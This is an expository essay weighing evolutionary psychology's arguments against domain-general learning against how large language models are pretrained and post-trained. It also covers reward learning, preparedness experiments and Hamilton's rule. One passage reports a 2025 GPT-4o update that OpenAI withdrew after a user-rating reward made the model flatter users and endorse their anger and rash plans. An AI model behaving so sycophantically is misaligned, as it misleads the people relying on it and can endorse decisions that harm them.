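# Arguments against domain-general learning in evolutionary psychology, and the evidence from large language models

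## What the dispute is about: general learners, specialized mechanisms and innateness

Evolutionary psychology is the study of the human mind as a product of natural selection. Its best-known form, which the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby developed from the late 1980s, holds that the mind consists largely of specialized mechanisms. Each evolved because it solved a recurring problem for human ancestors, such as finding food, choosing a mate or avoiding predators. An older and simpler view is that a mind starts with a few all-purpose methods of learning and gets everything else from experience. Such methods are domain-general mechanisms, meaning that they apply the same procedures to every subject matter, whether food, faces, kin or grammar. In *Origins of domain specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) wrote that it is "in principle impossible" for a human psychology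 of nothing but domain-general mechanisms to have evolved.

They gave three reasons. First, success means different things in different domains (helping a brother is usually a good choice, but having sex with him is a mistake), so a general learner has no single measure of success that tracks reproduction. Second, many of the facts that good decisions depend on, such as the harm inbreeding does, show up only over generations, so no individual can learn them in a lifetime. Third, a learner without built-in guidance must consider every alternative it can define, which takes far longer than any animal has.

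"Success" has a technical meaning here. In evolutionary biology the fitness of a design is its contribution to its own spread through later generations, and an adaptive problem is a recurrent problem whose solution promoted reproduction. An adaptation is a trait that organisms have today because it raised their ancestors' fitness. Happiness doesn't come into it. Sexual jealousy may do no good to anybody's well-being, as Cosmides and Tooby point out, and that has no bearing on why it evolved. Nor does an adaptation have to be useful now. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* separates adaptations from traits that are currently adaptive: appetites that served small bands of hunter-gatherers serve people badly in a city full of fast food. (The same article doubts that human minds have stood still since then, since 10,000 years is about 400 generations, and strong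 selection can do a good deal in that time.)

Cosmides and Tooby also make a weaker argument, from efficiency. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, because a monkey should climb a tree to escape a leopard, dive into the bushes to escape an eagle, and stand up and search the grass for a snake. If there were only one call, listeners would not know which of these to do. When two problems have different solutions, two specialized mechanisms will generally work better than one compromise. This is a reason to expect specialization, and exceptions would weaken it only a little, whereas a single working counterexample would refute the impossibility claim.

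### The Standard Social Science Model

The impossibility claim was directed at what Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, called the Standard Social Science Model. They reconstructed its reasoning as follows. Infants everywhere start out much the same, but adults in different societies differ enormously. Something that is the same everywhere cannot explain differences, so human nature cannot explain what adults think and do. Infants also lack nearly every adult skill, so they must get their mental organization from outside, and the obvious source is the society that existed before them. A mind that can absorb any culture needs learning mechanisms that favor no content over any other. On this view, psychologists look for the general laws of learning, and anthropologists and sociologists explain the rest.

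By the 1970s and 1980s, few people would defend a literal blank slate. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz said that nobody serious held that view, and described the mind instead as dependent on "programs" that culture supplies. Tooby and Cosmides thought this changed little, because scholars had replaced the blank slate with "blank cognitive procedures". They also argued that skills infants lack need not be learned, since teeth and breasts are also absent at birth and develop without teaching.

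It is unclear how many scholars ever held the whole model. Tooby and Cosmides admit that their sketch distorts real differences among hundreds of bodies of thought. They also note that psychologists had always allowed a few drives with definite content, such as hunger, thirst and sexual motivation, as additions to the central machinery of learning. This concession is important because the impossibility claim, read strictly, covers only minds with "nothing but" general mechanisms, so it doesn't apply to a general learner that also has these drives.

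Cosmides and Tooby also accept that some mechanisms may be domain-general, so long as specialized ones surround them. A 2007 paper from the same school, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, grants that the mind presumably contains several relatively content-free programs. The two sides still disagree about how much specialized equipment a mind needs at the start, and what kind.

### General or specialized, innate or learned

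Whether a mechanism is general or specialized is a separate question from whether it is innate or learned, and much confusion comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to both.

The word "innate" is ambiguous. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, uses it to mean "unlearned", which is the clearest usage available. An innate trait can still change. For example, people dislike bitter tastes without having learned to, but many come to enjoy coffee. An innate trait also need not be universal or present in early infancy, though Carruthers counts both as evidence that a trait is innate.

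On this definition, everyone in the debate believes in innate mechanisms, since a creature that starts with nothing cannot learn how to learn. Tooby and Cosmides make the same point about the dispute between the behaviorist B. F. Skinner and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Both posited evolved mechanisms, but Skinner's principles of conditioning apply to every situation, while Chomsky's mechanisms apply only to language. Carruthers writes that the real disagreement is over how many innate learning mechanisms there are and how widely each applies.

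The two questions give four combinations:

| | General | Specialized |
|---|---|---|
| **Innate** | Associative learning, which links any two things that regularly occur together | A reflex-like fear, such as flinching from something that rushes at the face |
| **Learned** | A study habit, such as testing oneself on whatever one has just read | Reading |

Defenders of the Standard Social Science Model hold that innate mechanisms are general, apart from a few drives, and that people learn their specialized skills. Cosmides and Tooby argue that many mechanisms are both innate and specialized. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that adult minds do contain specialized mechanisms, but that children build many of them by general learning from the culture around them, much as they learn to read. The older debate mostly overlooked this position. No side argues mainly for learned general habits,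 although schools try hard to teach them.

A single behavior can involve both learning and innate specialization. In an experiment described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a laboratory-raised monkey with no fear of snakes began to fear them after watching another monkey react fearfully to one. Watching a monkey react fearfully to flowers did not produce a fear of flowers. The monkey learned its fear of snakes, but its readiness to learn that fear and not a fear of flowers looks innate and specialized.

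Evidence that a mechanism is specialized therefore leaves open where the mechanism came from. To conclude that it is innate, evolutionary psychologists add a further premise. According to *Cecelia Heyes, Cognitive Gadgets*, a review of Heyes's book, they argue that the evidence available to a learner is too thin for any general method to produce the specialized knowledge that people have, and infer that genetic evolution must have supplied it. This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which Chomsky made famous for grammar. Without this argument, specialization in adults is equally good evidence for Heyes's account.

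Cosmides and Tooby define a domain-general architecture as one with no domain-specific knowledge and no domain-specific procedures. "Content-free learner" is a better name for what they argue against, because many general learners are not content-free. A learner can use the same procedures in every domain and still start out with information about particular subjects, and critics have objected that such a learner might do as well as a mind full of modules.

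### Fodor's modules and functional modules

The word "module" has caused as much trouble as "innate". The philosopher Jerry Fodor brought it into wide use with *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which listed nine features typical of modules, including speed, automatic operation, a fixed location in the brain and encapsulation. Fodor later treated encapsulation as the most important. It means that information elsewhere in the mind cannot influence the module's processing. For example, a person who has measured two lines and knows they are equal may still see one as longer because of a visual illusion. Fodor thought that systems for perception and language were modular in this sense, but that reasoning and decision-making were not, because they can draw on anything a person knows.

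Evolutionary psychologists extended modularity to reasoning and decision-making, a view called massive modularity, but they defined modules differently from Fodor. For Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, a module is a mechanism with a specialized function, which may or may not be fast, automatic or encapsulated. They complain that critics keep refuting Fodor's version instead. In 2002, the psychologist David DeSteno and colleagues asked people how jealous various scenarios would make them while they held a string of digits in memory. Because this changed people's answers, DeSteno's team concluded that the judgments were not automatic, and hence that no evolved jealousy module produced them. Barrett and Kurzban reply that the same reasoning would imply that vision didn't evolve, since people who are busy counting the passes in a ball game often fail to notice a person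 in a gorilla suit walking through it.

They also deny that modules must develop from a genetic blueprint. They say evolutionary psychologists claim only "reliable development", meaning that in a normal environment, genes and experience together produce the specialized mechanism in each generation. They find it plausible that heavy practice gives a literate adult a separate module for reading, which no ancestor could have had.

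This broader notion is easier to defend, but it weakens the impossibility claim. Barrett and Kurzban count even the rule "if p then q; p; therefore q" as domain-specific, because it operates only on if-then statements, and they conclude that no natural line separates domain-specific from domain-general mechanisms. The impossibility claim needs such a line, because if every mechanism with input requirements is domain-specific, a mind made only of domain-general mechanisms is impossible by definition, regardless of how evolution works. The claim is substantive only as an argument against the content-free learner.

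### How engineers make a large language model

Until large language models appeared, nobody could point to a general learner with wide competence, and the argument stayed largely abstract.

A language model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers design the network's layout and the rule for changing the weights, and set the initial weights at random. At this point the network has no information about grammar, kinship, snakes or anything else, and its output is gibberish.

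Pretraining comes next. A computer cuts a very large collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then compares this forecast with the token that actually follows. If the network gave that token the probability *p*, its error, or loss, is

*L* = −ln *p*.

Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". A network that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2 has a loss of about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is only about 0.1. The program works out how the loss would change if each weight *w* were slightly larger, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

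new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (∂*L*/∂*w*),

where *η* sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent. The program repeats it over an enormous quantity of text, and the rule is the same for recipes, proofs and love letters.

A pretrained model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions or following instructions, so developers adjust its weights further in post-training. They use examples of good answers, people's ratings of the model's replies, or rewards for completing tasks such as writing a working program. In this stage, people decide what counts as a good result. The International AI Safety Report (2026) attributes a growing share of recent progress to techniques developers apply after initial training, so "one training procedure" is a simplification.

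### The apparent refutation

In 1994 Cosmides and Tooby said that the problems Pleistocene people solved "would defeat any modern artificial intelligence system". Readers who have used a language model may feel that this argument is out of date. Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, expressed this reaction in the comments on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a dialogue between the blogger Scott Alexander and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had cited the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that people solve better when it concerns catching cheats, as evidence that humans are not blank slates. Sotala's sense was that modern machine learning had "basically disproven" the argument that such results require a separate module for detecting cheats. Sotala also felt that it cast doubt on massive modularity as a whole, since findings that evolutionary psychologists used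 to explain with innate modules now looked like something GPT could produce. Sotala added that this intuition had shifted over several years, had never been thought through explicitly, and might be wrong.

Another participant answered that a model like GPT would probably have modules too, but learned ones. The image model CLIP contains a neuron that responds to Spider-Man, though no engineer programmed it to. A further comment distinguished whether the trained brain is modular from what is innate in it. Suppose, as the forum essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* proposes, that the genome builds one large learning algorithm and the brain learns the rest from experience. The universal learner would then be the right account of what is innate, whether or not the trained brain turned out to be modular. Specialized parts inside a trained network therefore don't support Cosmides and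 Tooby, whose argument requires such parts to exist before learning starts.

Sotala's reaction is a serious objection to the claim that a general procedure cannot produce wide competence. But a language model shows only one way of getting that competence, and children may get theirs by another. Cosmides and Tooby also complained that psychologists study how people acquire knowledge and neglect how they regulate action. Their hardest cases concern action and motive, such as how much to risk for a brother, whom to desire and when to run. A language model can explain incest avoidance very well without having any sexual desires to regulate, so its explanation is not evidence that general learning can produce the motive.

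## Whether learning can have one measure of success in every domain

The first of Cosmides and Tooby's three reasons concerns error. An animal that learns by trial and error tries something, registers how it went, and becomes more or less likely to do it again. Something in the animal has to settle what counts as going well. Cosmides and Tooby argue in four steps that no single standard could do so for every kind of problem:

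1. Learning by trial and error requires a definition of error.
2. What counts as an error, judged by its effect on fitness, differs from domain to domain.
3. So no domain-independent criterion of success or failure correlates with fitness.
4. So there must be as many domain-specific mechanisms as there are domains with incommensurate definitions of success, meaning definitions that no common standard covers.

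Their main example is about relatives. Suppose a hunter-gatherer with a purely general learning mechanism has somehow worked out that sex is necessary for having children. Having sex at every opportunity would still be a mistake, because children whose parents are close relatives tend to do badly. Suppose the learner has somehow discovered this too, and avoids sex with kin. A learner who extends this lesson to avoiding kin altogether will stop feeding a hungry brother, which is also a mistake, since helping relatives often promotes fitness (Hamilton's rule gives the exact condition). How the learner should treat a brother depends on the domain, and the lesson about sex doesn't include where it stops applying.

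Bargains and threats are a subtler pair of cases. Someone who makes a bargain can cheat in only one way, by taking the benefit without giving what was agreed in return. Someone who makes a threat can break it in two ways, by bluffing or by carrying out the punishment after the victim has given in. Cosmides and Tooby say that a single mechanism for learning about both would have to learn a separate set of rules for each, plus rules for when to use each set. They mean this as a very demanding test, but a single learner could in principle pass it.

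Hardly anyone disputes the first two steps. The third is too strong as stated, because fitness itself is a domain-independent criterion. Someone who could foresee everything could score sex, meals and encounters with lions by their effect on the number of copies of one's genes in later generations. The argument needs a weaker claim, that no standard an animal can use during its life tracks fitness across all domains. Whether that is true depends on what an animal can observe, which is the subject of their second reason, so the first reason is not fully independent of the second. Most critics have challenged the fourth step instead.

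### From many standards to many mechanisms

Cosmides and Tooby support the fourth step by joking that a woman who chose a mate with the taste preferences she uses for food would choose a very strange mate. The philosopher David Buller, in *Evolutionary Psychology: A Critique*, replies that this confuses a behavior with the mechanism that produces it. Suppose a girl learns by copying her parents. She sees them pick plump, juicy peaches and does the same. When she later needs a mate, the same habit of copying leads her to watch how older women choose men, not to look for a plump and juicy man. The mechanism is general, but its inputs and outputs are specific to the problem.

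Buller does not claim that people choose mates this way. The example assumes that the people the girl copies already choose well and that she already wants to do as they do. Copying passes on a standard of success, but the example does not explain where that standard came from. It still shows that different solutions do not have to come from different mechanisms.

Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, objects to the same step on different grounds, arguing that the error argument works only against a content-free learner. A general mechanism that starts out with some information could have the various standards of error built in, so it would not have to learn them. Samuels calls this the Library Model, in which general reasoning processes consult specialized, innate bodies of information, much as one reader can use both a cookbook and a road atlas.

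Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, respond to a similar suggestion from Fodor, that a perfectly general learner might be born knowing a lot. They find the idea "baffling". They argue that a learner born knowing that there are two sexes, that it had a mother, and that it should keep away from other people's open sores isn't general, because it is better prepared for a world where these things hold than for one where they don't. This is correct on their definition of "general", but it only relabels Samuels's design and doesn't refute it. The fourth step was about how many mechanisms a mind must have.

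A more serious weakness of the Library Model is that information does not motivate. Samuels describes bodies of knowledge as inert until some mechanism uses them. A mind might contain the sentence "sex with siblings is an error" and be no less attracted to a sibling. Similarly, many people smoke even though they know it is harmful. A standard of error can guide trial-and-error learning only if meeting or missing it changes what the learner does next.

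### One learner with many innate rewards

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from rewards and penalties, has a standard way to build this in. The learner keeps an estimate of how rewarding each action is in each situation. After acting, it receives a number, the reward *r*, and corrects the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (*r* − old estimate),

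where *α* is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Nothing in this rule refers to food or kin. All of that is in *r*, and *r* may come from any number of sources.

To restate the kin example in these terms, let *k* be the learner's estimate of how closely related another person is, from 0 for a stranger to 0.5 for a full sibling. Suppose evolution has built in a reward of 1 − 4*k* for sex and 4*k* − 1 for giving help (the numbers are made up). Sex with a stranger is then worth +1 and with a sibling −1, while helping a stranger is worth −1 and helping a sibling +1. The learner will find all four values with one learning rule, even though error is defined differently for sex and for helping. If it wrongly extends "avoid my brother" from sex to helping, it will start to correct its estimate of the value of helping him the first time it does so and receives +1.

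Older theories of learning already combined a single learning process with several innate standards of success. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) point out in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology* that even operant conditioning, in which consequences make a behavior more or less frequent, presupposes that a few consequences, such as food, water and pain, are reinforcing from the start.

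The restated example does need the number *k*, and their own research is relevant here. With the psychologist Debra Lieberman, they proposed that the mind computes a "kinship index" for each familiar person from cues that would have been reliable among hunter-gatherers. One cue is having seen one's own mother care for the other person as a baby. Another is the number of years the two lived together as children. Both cues predicted how disgusted people were by the idea of sex with a sibling and how much they would do for that sibling. Conscious belief about who was a sibling did not predict the aversion once the researchers accounted for the years of living together.

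These results favor a specialized kin detector over general reasoning about family trees. Tooby and Cosmides stress that the detector is a learning mechanism, built for one narrow task and unlike conditioning. But in their model, a single index of kinship feeds two motivational systems, lowering sexual attraction to relatives and raising willingness to help them. So the two domains in their original example share the mechanism that learns who is kin, but differ in the motives attached to it. The experiments did not test whether one learner or several then works out what to do about those motives.

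Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, proposes a division of the whole brain along these lines in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). A "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex and makes up about 96 percent of the brain by volume, starts life with nothing useful in it and has to learn everything. A "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the rewards. It is innate and contains many specific circuits for hunger, pain, fear, sexual arousal and so on.

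In this design, the steering subsystem cannot read the learned concepts. The pattern of activity that stands for "my brother" takes shape during a person's life, so no gene can refer to it. To solve this problem, Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem has some crude senses of its own, and that the brain trains predictors on the subsystem's reactions. For example, a crawling thing on the arm sets off an innate flinch. A predictor that receives signals from the cortex then learns which thoughts tend to come before the flinch, and eventually the thought of a spider alone produces some of the fear. A small set of innate reactions can thus become attached to concepts that did not exist when those reactions evolved.

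Byrnes offers this as a hypothesis, and the claim that the cortex learns from scratch is controversial among neuroscientists. But the hypothesis only has to be workable to answer the fourth step. It also keeps much of what Cosmides and Tooby argued for, since the steering subsystem is a large collection of innate, specialized machinery. If each reward circuit counts as a "mechanism", there are about as many mechanisms as definitions of success. But the design does not need a separate learner in each domain.

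Evolution would also have had reason to reward things other than reproduction. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto studied this by simulation in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They kept two quantities apart: fitness *F*, which scores an agent's whole life from outside, and the reward function *R*, which the agent learns from while it lives. The best reward function is the one whose learners end up fittest on average:

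*R*\* = the *R* that maximizes the expected value of *F*(life of an agent that learns from *R*).

In one of their simulated worlds, food lay in one corner of a grid and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and its fitness was the amount of time it spent not hungry, so drinking contributed to fitness only indirectly. The researchers searched through many possible reward functions, always with the same learning algorithm, and the best ones penalized thirst as well as hunger. Agents rewarded only for fitness took longer to learn that water was useful, and they did worse over a limited lifetime. This supports Cosmides and Tooby on the value of built-in standards but counts against them on the number of learners, because one general learner did well when given specific rewards.

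### Whether one reward could be enough

A more radical reply is that a learner doesn't need many different rewards. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward. They describe a squirrel whose only reward is satisfying its hunger. To do well, the squirrel must recognize nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from finding out. On this view, perception, memory and social skill all follow from this one aim, provided the world is complicated enough to require them.

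On this view, the many local definitions of error follow from a single definition. Being cheated is bad because the person cheated loses food. Silver and colleagues' best evidence comes from games. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, and its only reward was the result: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Mistakes in the opening are very different from mistakes in the endgame, when the king should take an active part. AlphaZero learned to avoid both kinds without anyone defining them. So differences between domains do not by themselves show that a learner must be given a separate criterion for each, because it may be able to work out those criteria itself.

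But AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess in training, and an animal cannot learn from an error that kills it. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of being eaten by a lion. Pain and fear are useful to an animal with one life because they come before the final result. Silver and colleagues offered no guarantee about how much experience a reward-maximizing learner would need. Their hypothesis also takes the reward as given, although the choice of reward matters, since a squirrel that cared only about hunger would have no offspring.

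Other critics have doubted that a single number can express everything an agent should aim at. Peter Vamplew and colleagues, in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), argue that natural agents have several drives at once, and that an agent which keeps its objectives separate can change their priority as circumstances change without learning everything again. David Abel and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), proved that some simple tasks fit no reward of the usual kind, where the reward depends only on the present situation and action. Take the instruction "always move in the same direction, whichever you like" on a grid. If always going left and always going right are both to be optimal, then left and right must be equally good at every square, and an agent that keeps switching between them is optimal as well. (Precup and Singh were authors of this paper too.)

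Even so, the fourth step fails. Vamplew and colleagues want several rewards inside one agent, which is compatible with one learning process. The word "incommensurate" is also a problem for Cosmides and Tooby. An animal that is hungry and frightened at the same time must either eat or run, so something in it has to weigh its standards against each other, however separate they are.

### Truth, desire and the next token

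Fodor gave the shortest reply to the error argument in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). He said that success has general criteria, since a belief succeeds if it is true and an action succeeds if it achieves what the agent wants. These criteria apply to food, kin and lions alike.

Fodor's criterion for successful action is getting what one wants, but this promotes fitness only if one wants the right things. A man whose strongest desire is to sleep with his sister would meet the criterion by doing so, without promoting his fitness. The criterion applies in every domain, but what counts as success depends on a person's desires, which Cosmides and Tooby say evolution shaped.

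The half about belief is much stronger. True beliefs do not always improve fitness (jumping at ten sticks may do less harm than stepping on one snake), but a creature with mostly true beliefs about snakes, siblings and bargains would have solved a large part of its problems. In practice, a learner cannot compare its beliefs directly with the truth, but it can compare its predictions with what happens next, and this is how a language model learns in pretraining.

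The loss, −ln *p*, depends only on the probability *p* that the network gave to the token that came next. Suppose one text begins "The keys to the cabinet" and continues with "are". Another records the opening moves of a chess game, and the next token is a knight move. A third begins "In most societies, marriage between a brother and a sister is" and continues with "forbidden". If the network gave the right token a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69 in all three cases. If it gave 0.05, its loss is 3.0. The network must learn entirely different things to reduce its loss in each case, but the loss is calculated in the same way.

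This loss is also a good criterion for acquiring knowledge because, whatever the subject, a learner gets the lowest average loss by giving its best estimate of the probabilities. Suppose that after a certain phrase one word follows 70 percent of the time and another word 30 percent. A network that assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. Overconfident probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 raise the average to 0.76, and overly cautious ones of 0.5 and 0.5 raise it to 0.69.

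The standard is accuracy in predicting text, which differs from truth because people write many falsehoods and a good predictor must predict those too. Even so, this single standard has been enough for a learner to pick up grammar, chess notation and the anthropology of marriage. The fourth step is therefore wrong as a claim about acquiring knowledge, because different subjects do not require different definitions of error, let alone different learners.

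Cosmides and Tooby can fairly answer that they were talking about the regulation of action. They list any problem that "involves motivation" among those that general mechanisms cannot solve, and the third step of their argument was about criteria that correlate with fitness. The next-token loss doesn't correlate with anyone's fitness. A pretrained model can continue a letter from a devoted sister or one from a swindler, and its loss is lowest when it continues each convincingly.

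A system can use prediction to guide action indirectly, by predicting what a competent person would do and then doing it. Buller's example of the girl with the peaches works the same way. The system's standards come from the people it copies, who got them in some other way. The prediction loss answers the argument from error for knowledge, but it doesn't explain where the standards for action come from.

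### Who supplies the rewards in post-training

Developers who want a model to act in some ways and not in others have to supply further criteria, and they use several. One is human ratings. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked different answers to the same request. The researchers then trained a second network, a reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that agreed with the rankings. For each pair of answers its loss was

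−ln *σ*(*r*<sub>better</sub> − *r*<sub>worse</sub>), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the other answer, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. The language model then learned by reinforcement to produce answers with high scores. The formula is as general as the next-token loss, but everything specific about this measure of success comes from the contractors and the instructions OpenAI gave them. OpenAI told contractors to prioritize helpfulness when they labeled training data, but later told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

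Helpfulness and safety can conflict, so for *Llama 2* (2023) Meta trained a separate reward model for each and used a simple rule to choose between them. If the request came from a set that the developers had marked as potentially dangerous, or if the safety score fell below 0.15, the reward was the safety score. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score. This is very close to what Cosmides and Tooby described, with different definitions of error in different domains and a further rule about when to apply each. But Meta used both reward models to train a single language model with a single learning procedure.

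A measure of success can also come from written principles. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model pairs of answers along with a principle, such as a request to choose the less harmful one, and used the model's choices in place of human ratings of harmlessness. People still rated helpfulness, and the researchers wrote the principles, so the method required less human judgment, but that judgment still came from people.

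For some tasks a program can check the result, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running a model's code against a set of tests. Such checks are now a large part of training models to reason. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used them for mathematics, programming and logic. For more open-ended requests, it used reward models trained on human preferences. The standards differed even for those requests, because DeepSeek judged helpfulness by only the final summary that the user would read, and harmlessness by the whole response, including the reasoning. A mathematical check depends less on anyone's taste than a rating does, though somebody still has to choose the problems and decide that solving them is worth a reward.

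So post-training uses one learner but many criteria, which researchers, contractors, users and test writers supply. The learner did not discover for itself that it should be polite or that its code should pass tests. In this respect, the developers play the role that natural selection plays in Cosmides and Tooby's account. Whether a trained model pursues those criteria as its own aims is a separate question.

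What a language model learns in training can also extend too far. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and rash plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. A user's approval is a reasonable measure of success when the request is for a birthday poem, but a poor one when the user is asking whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine.

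## Learning what no individual can observe in a lifetime

A woman who has a child with her brother may notice that the child is sickly. But many children in a hunter-gatherer camp are sickly, and she cannot know how a child by another man would have done. The harm of inbreeding is a difference between averages, and it becomes clear only across many families. Cosmides and Tooby's second reason is that much of what an animal would need to know about fitness is like this. Their argument runs as follows:

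1. A content-free learner can know only what general procedures can work out from its perceptions.
2. The effects of many actions on fitness are statistical and emerge over generations.
3. So no content-free learner can find out in its lifetime which of those actions promote fitness.
4. Natural selection does register such effects, because designs with better results become more common.
5. So an animal that handles such problems well must owe this to built-in guidance from natural selection.

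The fourth step requires no foresight. If people with a mild distaste for sex with siblings leave slightly more descendants than people without it, the distaste spreads, even if nobody works out why. Cosmides and Tooby describe this as an experiment run on millions of individuals over thousands of generations. They concede that an ordinary learner could pick up some of the regularities, but argue that it could not learn many others.

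Their examples mix two kinds of difficulty. Anyone can learn that snakes are dangerous by watching a neighbor die of a snakebite, but learning it by one's own trial and error may be fatal. The harm from inbreeding is much harder to see, even for someone who lives a long time and pays attention. Only cases like inbreeding support the claim that learning is impossible, while cases like snakebite support the weaker claim that learning without help is dangerous.

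### Hamilton's rule and the unreliable teacher

Their best example is about how much to help a relative. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a tendency to help relatives can spread if it leads an animal to help when

*C* < *rB*.

Here *C* is the cost to the helper and *B* is the benefit to the relative, both measured in offspring. The relatedness *r* is the chance that the relative inherited the same copy of a given gene from a shared ancestor. It is ½ for a full sibling and ¼ for a half sibling.

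Suppose that if a woman helped her brother, she would have 3 fewer children and he would have 5 more. (Real favors have much smaller effects, but the arithmetic is the same.) For her, *rB* is ½ × 5 = 2.5, which is less than 3, so genes that led people to help on these terms would become rarer. For her brother, the loss counts only half because it falls on his sister, and 1.5 is much less than 5. Their mother is equally related to both of them, so the loss and the gain have the same weight for her, and 3 is less than 5.

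| Person | Selection favors wanting the help if | With *C* = 3 and *B* = 5 | Benefit needed when *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | *C* < ½*B* | 3 > 2.5: refuse | More than 6 |
| Mother | *C* < *B* | 3 < 5: help | More than 3 |
| Brother | ½*C* < *B* | 1.5 < 5: help | More than 1.5 |

When the benefit is between 3 and 6, selection favors a mother who urges her daughter to help and a daughter who refuses. The conflict is greater with half siblings. Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016) calculate in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures* that a son should value his own welfare twice as much as a full brother's and four times as much as a maternal half sister's. His mother should want him to value all three equally.

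So a child who tried to learn the rule could not tell from what happens after she shares her food whether she shared too much. The people best placed to teach her would also have evolved to teach her a different rule.

This is a strong argument against learning the rule from instruction, but a weaker argument that the rule itself must be innate. Children have wants of their own, so they do not simply absorb what their mothers want. A girl who strongly wanted her own dinner and cared somewhat about her brother would give in to her mother only sometimes. With the right strengths of feeling, she might come close to following Hamilton's rule without representing it in her mind, and Cosmides and Tooby require only approximate agreement. She would still need to care more about her brother than about a stranger, and that difference in feeling would need an explanation.

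### Rats, nausea and snakes

If natural selection has built in guidance of this sort, animals should learn some connections much more easily than others. Psychologists call this preparedness. *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966) reports the classic demonstration, an experiment on rats. The rats drank sweetened water from a tube, and each lick set off a flash of light and a click. Some of the rats then received electric shocks, and others received X-rays that made them ill. Afterwards the researchers tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The shocked rats avoided only the water paired with light and noise, while the rats that had been ill avoided only the sweet water.

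A learner that linked any two things that occurred together would have learned to avoid both kinds of water. Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia (1981) recalled that some reviewers complained of too many treatments and others of too few. His team repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste and got the same pattern. Shock made rats avoid a size, and illness made them avoid a taste. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a retrospective, acknowledges that the original experiment lacked important controls but reports that later research addressed the problem.

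People learn in a similar way. *Classical Conditioning* retells a story by the psychologist Martin Seligman, who ate steak with béarnaise sauce one evening and was sick that night, probably from flu. Afterwards he could no longer stand the sauce, and learning about the flu did not help, but he developed no aversion to the restaurant or the other guests.

These results show an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another that fits its data equally well. After a single illness, a rat's experience fits "sweet water causes illness" and "flashing lights cause illness" equally well, but the rat draws the first conclusion. So even associative learning, the standard example of a general mechanism, links some things more readily than others. But the experiments involve only things a rat can observe. A rat with no bias could eventually discover that food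 causes nausea and lights do not, but it would have to survive more poisonings first.

The experiments with monkeys, snakes and flowers described earlier have the same limit. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, used monkeys because those raised in a laboratory have no experience of snakes, whereas all adult humans have heard about them. The researchers filmed two monkeys reacting with terror to snakes, then edited the tapes so that exactly the same behavior appeared to be a reaction to a toy snake in one version and to silk flowers in the other. Twenty-two laboratory-raised monkeys each watched one version over 12 sessions. The researchers tested them by placing food where a monkey had to reach over the toy snake or the flowers to get it.

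Before the training, both groups reached for the food quickly. Afterwards, the monkeys that had watched the snake tapes hesitated much longer over the toy snake and showed more signs of distress, such as grimacing or clutching the cage. The monkeys that had watched the flower tapes reached over the flowers as quickly as before.

In a second experiment, 20 monkeys watched tapes of other monkeys reacting to a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. The observers came to fear the crocodile if the monkeys on the tape feared it and were calm with the rabbit. When the taped monkeys instead feared the rabbit and were calm with the crocodile, the observers feared neither toy. This second result shows that not just any frightening film makes monkeys wary of reptiles.

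In an earlier experiment by Cook and Mineka, monkeys learned at about the same rate whether snakes or flowers on videotape signaled a food reward. The flowers were noticeable enough, but the monkeys did not easily connect them with fear. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that monkeys just pay more attention to snakes, and that this visual bias could feed an entirely general system for learning fear. It is unclear exactly what the monkeys recognized. The toys did not move or smell, so quick movement and slime cannot be the explanation. Cook and Mineka also admit that there is little direct evidence that crocodiles preyed on the ancestors of these monkeys.

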